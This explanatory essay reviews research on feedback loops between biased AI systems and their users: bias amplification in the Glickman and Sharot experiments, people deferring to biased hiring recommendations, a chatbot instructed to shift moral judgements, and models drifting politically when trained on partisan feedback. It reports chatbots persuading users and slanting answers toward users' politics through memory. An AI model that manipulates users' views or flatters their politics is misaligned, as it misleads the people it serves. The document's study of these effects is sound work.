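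The network exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were right only 63% of the time, so guessing the more common answer often worked, as it did with the "nurse" tags in the earlier photo example. Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by training the network on other labels. When the labels were correct except for a few switched to create a 3-point lean toward "more sad", the network reproduced the lean without enlarging it. When the labels were random but had the same lean, it classified every set as more sad.

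### Human partners and the "AI" label

The researchers also ran the chain with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the first group did. When another 50 people worked with answers from this second group, their own judgements did not shift.

The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, but people may also trust a machine more, and this comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations. Glickman and Sharot therefore repeated the last stage with false labels, telling some people that the network was a person and others that the human answers came from an AI.

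| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change | 11% |

Both the content of the answers and their label influenced people. Labeling human answers as AI output almost tripled how often people deferred to them. Chatbot answers are always labeled as AI, so the same effect may apply to them. But each trial of the face task lasted only half a second, which gave people unusually little reason to trust their own judgment.

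### Would another round make the bias worse?

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the later participants' answers, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how biased its training data would have been. The first group leaned 3 points toward "more sad" and the network leaned 15 points, about five times as much. The people who worked with the network then moved by 6.4 points on average, roughly two fifths of its bias. A second network would therefore have started from data about twice as biased as the first network's data. If each network exaggerates the bias in its data fivefold, the bias grows from round to round as long as people take on more than a fifth of the network's bias.

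That estimate depends heavily on the network exaggerating the bias in the original answers. If those answers had been accurate apart from a small bias, the network's bias would have stayed at 3 points, people would have picked up little more than 1 point, and the bias would have faded. People moved toward the network's answers but not past them, so in this experiment the network amplified the bias and its users passed on part of the amplified bias.

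People also corrected themselves when they worked alone. The first group chose "more sad" 57% of the time in its first block of trials and 52% in the rest. A developer would get less biased answers from practised people working without AI assistance than from users of the network.

### Moving dots and pictures of financial managers

An accurate system can improve people's judgement in a similar way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, working with three simple algorithms for 30 trials each. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made large random errors.

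After working with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates leaned 2.7 points to the right, up from 0.6 at the start. That is a small share of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up with 50 people and five blocks of trials, the shift averaged about 5 points and grew over time. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and people improved more in a longer follow-up. Relative to their starting points, people gained as much accuracy from the accurate algorithm as bias from the biased one, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking users whether a chatbot has affected their opinions is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

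The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Glickman and Sharot note that men of all races make up about 44% of financial managers in the United States. Before and after seeing the generated pictures, 50 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. The six faces were a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. People chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time after. In a control group of 50 people who saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

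This experiment is closer to everyday life because participants only glanced at the generated images, as people often do online, seeing each group of three for 1.5 seconds. But they saw 100 groups, knew the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, and answered the same question immediately afterwards. Some may have treated the pictures as a hint about the expected answer, without changing their opinion of who works in finance.

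### Following an AI's racial preferences in hiring

Employers often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a reviewer resists racial bias.

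In the experiment, 528 Americans recruited online screened applicants for 16 jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, two were men from one other racial group, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two men from one racial group and only one from the other.

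Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés, and also tested it in the opposite direction. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates.

| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
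|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Under extreme bias, people still followed it about 85–90% of the time. A common summary is that people resisted only extreme bias, but this small difference may not reflect resistance to bias at all. If people had ignored the AI in a fifth of cases and favoured each group equally often in those cases, a 100% preference in the recommendations would have fallen to 90% in people's choices, while a 74% preference would have fallen only to 69%. The experiment could easily have missed that five-point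 gap, since even the gap between 77% and 70% was not statistically significant.

Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, the preference for white candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. An implicit association test measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking one beforehand seemed to make participants' choices about 13% less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is weak support for using such tests as a remedy.

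Following the AI was also fairly reasonable in this experiment, because the four main candidates were equally good and a recommendation could serve as a tie-breaker. Most participants had little or no hiring experience. On a real recruitment platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer to women and men than AI matching alone, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer. This is encouraging, but recruiters who search fairly on their own might still defer to a biased list they are given.

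The hiring experiment does not show that anyone's attitudes changed, because participants made their choices without AI first. A feedback loop may not require a change in attitudes, though, because an employer's records contain the recruiter's final choice. A model trained on those records would learn the earlier system's preferences as if they were human decisions.

### How long the change lasts

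Glickman and Sharot left open whether the bias they produced would last. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had already tested what happens just after the AI is removed. Participants sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells.

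In an experiment with 199 people, those who received AI advice misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those who didn't. After the researchers removed the advice, the first group still misclassified 18%, and the second 5%. The first group also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's error. More than half of that group said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

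The same researchers replicated the effect in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) and tested whether a warning could prevent it. The final experiment, with 243 people, gave these error rates on the samples the AI got wrong:

| Group | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI advice, warned that AI can be biased | 32% | 15% |
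| No AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning barely helped while the AI was giving advice. Afterwards, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never received advice, whereas the unwarned group did. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant, so the benefit is uncertain. An earlier experiment in the same paper found a clearer effect from the same warning. Each of these tests took place within a single session, and the last took about 13 minutes.

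Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people to rate the immorality of everyday misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the cases again.

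The chatbot always argued against the person's initial view. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of the people who returned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings in the control cases hardly changed. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate again, so these shifts could have occurred without the chatbot. The control cases are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

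The result shows that a short conversation can affect people for weeks, but the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The experiment did not test whether a sycophantic chatbot, which would agree with people's initial views, makes those views more extreme. The benefits of AI help do not necessarily last. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot reduced their belief in false news items but did not make them better at spotting new ones without it.

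### From users back to the model

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that a model can exaggerate a slight bias in human data, and that people can take on a model's bias. The last step of the loop, in which those people's changed behaviour makes the next model more biased, is an inference, because none of these researchers trained a new model on what participants did after exposure or fed that behaviour into a commercial system.

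*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites the hiring experiment and then says that biased decisions flow back into training data, so that bias compounds across generations of models, but it gives no measurements of that step. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* more cautiously says that such loops "can also exist" in areas such as hiring and policing.

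The inference is plausible when a company trains a model on people's decisions, such as hiring records. It is weaker for chatbots, which learn from what users write and approve. Someone who has become slightly more likely to picture a financial manager as a white man may never mention it in a chat or let it affect which replies they give a thumbs-up. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a biased or a neutral chatbot, collect their later messages and ratings, train a new model on each group's data, and compare the two models.

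## A 2026 experiment on political feedback and competing chatbots

If people with different politics choose different chatbots, and each company trains on its own users' ratings, the chatbots could drift apart politically. Each chatbot would then suit its existing users better and might attract more people with similar politics. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this combination of a sampling loop and a model loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

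The spiral has three links:

1. People choose chatbots partly by politics.
2. Training on its own audience changes a chatbot's political answers, including answers to questions the feedback did not cover.
3. Those changes influence which chatbots people choose next.

The researchers have experimental evidence for the first two. They assumed the third in a simulation and did not test it on people.

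### Do people choose chatbots by politics?

The evidence for the first link comes from a companion study by five of the same six researchers. In it, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok and less likely to pick Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one, so paying for accuracy did not remove it. Each side may have believed its favourite was more accurate.

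When participants chose again, 71% returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random among four. Some participants saw the brand names and others saw only neutral labels. The figures Törnberg and colleagues derived imply that about 77% returned when they knew the names and 65% when they didn't, so most of the tendency to return did not depend on the brand.

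Users sort themselves similarly on X. *@Grok Is This True?* examines about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users sent there to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two bots agreed with human fact-checkers about equally often on a sample of 100 posts (54.5% and 57.7%), so a difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the split.

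These gaps are moderate. With two chatbots and two equally large parties, a 19.9-point gap would give each chatbot an audience split about 60 to 40. A similar gap could give a less popular chatbot a more lopsided audience. If 30% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats used it, three quarters of its users would be Republicans.

The users of the most popular chatbot can't be nearly that lopsided. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of American adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. In the same survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Roughly nine in ten chatbot users therefore used ChatGPT. Even if all the chatbot users who didn't use ChatGPT had been Republicans, Democrats would have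 made up only about 59% of ChatGPT's partisan users. The people who rate its answers could still lean further to one side than its users do.

### Training copies of one model on opposite audiences

To test the second link, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback from simulated Democrats and Republicans. They used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that records how members of each party answered. The experiment went as follows:

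1. The researchers chose 500 questions on which the parties differed most, and had the original model write eight answers to each. Every answer had to pick one of the listed options.
2. They created 50 synthetic users per question. For one copy of the model, each user had a 90% chance of being a Democrat and a 10% chance of being a Republican. For the other copy, they reversed the odds.
3. Each synthetic user preferred the answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular one.
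4. The researchers trained each copy on its own audience's choices with direct preference optimisation.
5. They gave both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps and counted how often the two chose different options.

The third step exaggerates how united each party is. If 55% of Democrats support a policy and 45% oppose it, every synthetic Democrat prefers the answer that supports it, so the model never receives feedback reflecting the views of the other 45%. The researchers did this deliberately to produce a strong signal, and they list it among the study's limitations.

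The researchers trained three models and repeated the whole process five times for each. For two of the models, they also tried weaker training, which went through the data once instead of twice and used a learning rate a third as high.

| Model | Size | Different answers, stronger training | Different answers, weaker training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion weights | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 7 billion weights | 12.1% | 3.8% |
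| GPT-OSS | 20 billion weights | 20.6% | Not tested |

With weaker training, the two copies disagreed on only five or six of the 160 questions. The result therefore depended heavily on the strength of the training, and nobody outside the companies knows which setting is closer to what they do with users' ratings.

Some of the disagreement may come from chance in training. The researchers did not train two copies on the same audience to measure how much chance alone would make them differ. The direction of the differences is better evidence that the audience mattered. The researchers scored each answer a copy chose by subtracting the answer's support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. In all five runs for every model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience had the higher average score. If the direction were random, any one model would have a 1 in 32 chance of showing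 this result in all five runs.

That political difference was much smaller than the table might suggest. The numbers that Törnberg and colleagues used to calibrate their simulation imply an average gap of about 2 to 5 percentage points after stronger training and about 1 point after weaker training. The gap would have been about 16 points if the Qwen copies had disagreed on 41% of questions, always in the expected direction, and each disagreement had been between an answer supported by 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans and one supported by 40% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans. Many of their disagreements must therefore have been in the opposite direction or involved answers that divided the parties less.

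### Effects on topics outside the training

A company might try to prevent political drift by removing ratings on sensitive topics. To test a similar approach, the researchers divided many of the questions into four areas, including economic policy and foreign policy, removed one area before training, and then tested the copies only on that area.

Qwen's copies still disagreed on 39.8% of the questions on average, or 33.7% with differently worded instructions. They also kept about two thirds of the political gap with one wording and more than four fifths with the other. Mistral showed a stable political effect mainly on economic policy and welfare. In GPT-OSS, the direction of the effect varied with the topic and the wording. Foreign policy had only eight test questions, so the evidence there is especially weak.

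Törnberg and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen a model's associations between positions that tend to go together. For example, rewarding a model for a Democratic answer on taxes may also make it more likely to give one on immigration. Filtering out every rating on immigration would then solve only part of the problem, at least in a model like Qwen.

### Pooling the feedback

The researchers also used an even smaller Qwen model, with half a billion weights, to test whether more feedback from the same audience would push the copies further apart. As the number of synthetic users per question increased from 10 to 20 to 50, disagreement rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%, although the users' opinions had not become more extreme. But 50 users produce about five times as many training examples as 10, so longer training may explain the increase.

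The researchers also tested whether pooling would keep the copies from diverging. Pooling means training a system on feedback from all user groups instead of only its own audience. The researchers gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole surveyed population.

| Share of feedback from the common pool | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
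| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The political gap also fell, from 5.7 points to 0.9. With full pooling, the copies had different random samples from the same population and still disagreed on about six questions, which is roughly how much disagreement chance produces.

The researchers ran each test only once. The setting with 20 users and no pooling appears in both tests, with a result of 26.9% in one and 31.9% in the other. A five-point difference between two rows could therefore easily be due to chance, but the drop from 31.9% to 3.8% is far too large for chance to explain.

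The 75% row also helps estimate the effect with more realistic audiences. When three quarters of each copy's feedback is the same mixture, the two streams differ about as much as if the audiences were split 60–40 and 40–60, which is what the larger gap in the choice experiment would produce. At that level of pooling, the copies disagreed roughly six points more often than with full pooling. The comparison is inexact, but it suggests that present levels of sorting would have a much smaller effect than the 90–10 split did.

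### When small differences grow in the simulation

One round of training cannot show a spiral, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with 5,000 users and four chatbots. Each user and chatbot has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, and their opinions never change. The chatbots start close to zero, with small random differences.

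In each round, users choose a chatbot, and are more likely to choose one whose position is near their own. Each chatbot then moves 5% of the way toward the average feedback of its audience. At the same time, regularisation pulls it 1% of the way back to zero:

new position = old position + 0.05 × (audience average − old position) − 0.01 × old position.

Take a chatbot at 0.05 when the average of all four is zero. Whether it moves outward depends on its audience. If users care a lot about politics, a slight lean attracts many people from the right and puts off many from the left, so the audience's average is further out than the chatbot. If users care less, the audience stays mixed. A rough calculation from the paper's equations gives these results for the next round:

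| Users' sensitivity to politics | Pull back to zero | Audience average | Chatbot's next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the main simulation) | 1% | 0.082 | 0.0511 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.041 | 0.0491 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.082 | 0.0491 |

In the first row, the difference grows by about 2% a round, compounding. In the other two, it shrinks by about 2% a round and eventually almost disappears. With a 1% pull, the boundary between growth and shrinkage is at a sensitivity of about 2.9.

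The choice experiment cannot establish which side of that boundary real users are on, because the same partisan gap could result from people reacting strongly to subtle differences between chatbots or weakly to larger ones. Depending on how different the chatbots seemed to participants, the 19.9-point gap corresponds to a sensitivity of about 2 or 4, and the 10.3-point gap to about 1 or 2. The main simulation uses 4, near the top of this range. Törnberg and colleagues therefore do not predict that chatbots will split along party lines.

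They also tested what makes the differences between chatbots grow. In one test, users chose chatbots as usual, but the simulation shuffled their feedback among the chatbots at random. The differences largely disappeared, as they did when every chatbot learned from the average of all users. The differences were stronger when users tended to return to the same chatbot. When the differences grew, the chatbots' final order mostly matched their starting order, so an accidental lean at launch could become lasting without any company intending it.

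The simulation leaves out much, including price, quality and any political views that don't fit on a single left-right scale. Its chatbots also don't change their users' opinions, although biased systems did so in some laboratory experiments. Adding this effect might slow the spiral, because each growing chatbot remains more moderate than its average user and would tend to pull its audience toward the centre.

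### Would users notice the difference?

The evidence for the third link is the weakest because the choice experiment used existing AI systems. Nobody has tested whether people would choose differently between the copies trained on Democratic and Republican feedback, though Törnberg and colleagues propose a blinded experiment to test this. After weaker training, the copies differed on so few questions that most users might never notice.

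People choose chatbots by politics when the political difference between them is large enough. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants chose either a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot to check facts. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If the chatbots had learned from their users, the left-leaning one would have learned from a broad mix of people and the right-leaning one from a narrower group. Törnberg and colleagues, by contrast, gave their two copies equally lopsided audiences.

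A chatbot's reputation may affect how people react to it more than its answers do. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew that Grok had written them, but reactions to Perplexity's did not. Grok has an unusually political owner and a history of public failures, so people can have strong opinions about it without comparing its answers with other chatbots' answers.

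If people choose chatbots by reputation alone, training on separate audiences could still make the chatbots diverge, but the differences would eventually stop growing. In the simulation, a chatbot whose audience always averages 0.32, the figure for a 90–10 split, moves outward until it reaches about 0.27 and stays there. A spiral occurs only if the chatbot's movement makes its audience more extreme.

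### One chatbot that adapts to each user

A company could also keep users of every political view by having one model answer them differently depending on their politics. This might give users less reason to switch to a rival, but they would then be divided politically within one product instead of between competing ones.

Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training each model on a balanced mix of feedback in which every example stated the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, with a political gap of about 5 to 8 points. Qwen changed only 3–4% of its answers and had almost no gap. GPT-OSS was inconsistent. When the researchers trained separate copies of each model, Mistral had diverged least and Qwen most. This hints that a model may adapt in one of these ways instead of the other, but the evidence is weak because each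 model had only one run.

ChatGPT already adapts slightly to its users' politics through its memory feature. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test that Princeton researchers ran just before the November midterms. They had 160 users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers' slant from −3 to +3 without being told which ones were personalised. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on that scale.

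The shift was small and subtle, and the results are preliminary. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and the slant seemed to come from what its answers emphasised. Tests run from a new account would not detect the shift, just as they do not detect sycophancy.

### Whose views would the common pool represent?

Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling raises the question of "whose preferences define the shared target", so it is less neutral than it looks. The target in their test was the American public as surveyed by Pew, but a company with users in many countries has no such obvious choice.

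Even simply pooling ratings requires a political decision. Suppose one chatbot receives nine million ratings, 60% of them from the left, and another receives one million, 80% of them from the right. If the companies combine all the ratings, 56% come from the left. If they give each chatbot equal weight, the left's share is 40%. They could also give the left and right equal weight, but they would have to know or guess each user's politics. None of these methods includes people who never rate anything, or the half of American adults who don't use chatbots.

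Pooling, like filtering out trolls, can't remove a prejudice that most users share. It would make the chatbots agree with one another without making any of them fairer. The researchers therefore ask when minority claims should be protected from majority preferences. Differences between chatbots also have some value, because people can compare them and because a mistake in a single shared target would affect everyone. I think this objection is stronger against full pooling than against partial pooling, which removed much but not all of the divergence in the small Qwen test.

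Pooling also requires cooperation between competitors. A company can combine the ratings of all its own users, but if those users lean to one side, so will the pool. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common tests and independent audits, perhaps with governments setting standards so that companies needn't exchange raw user data. They expect voluntary cooperation to be difficult because companies want to protect their data and please their existing customers. Regularisation is easier, since a company can hold its model close to a fixed baseline without a rival's help. But someone has to choose that baseline, and real politics has no agreed equivalent of the one in the simulation, which is zero, the midpoint between two equally large groups.
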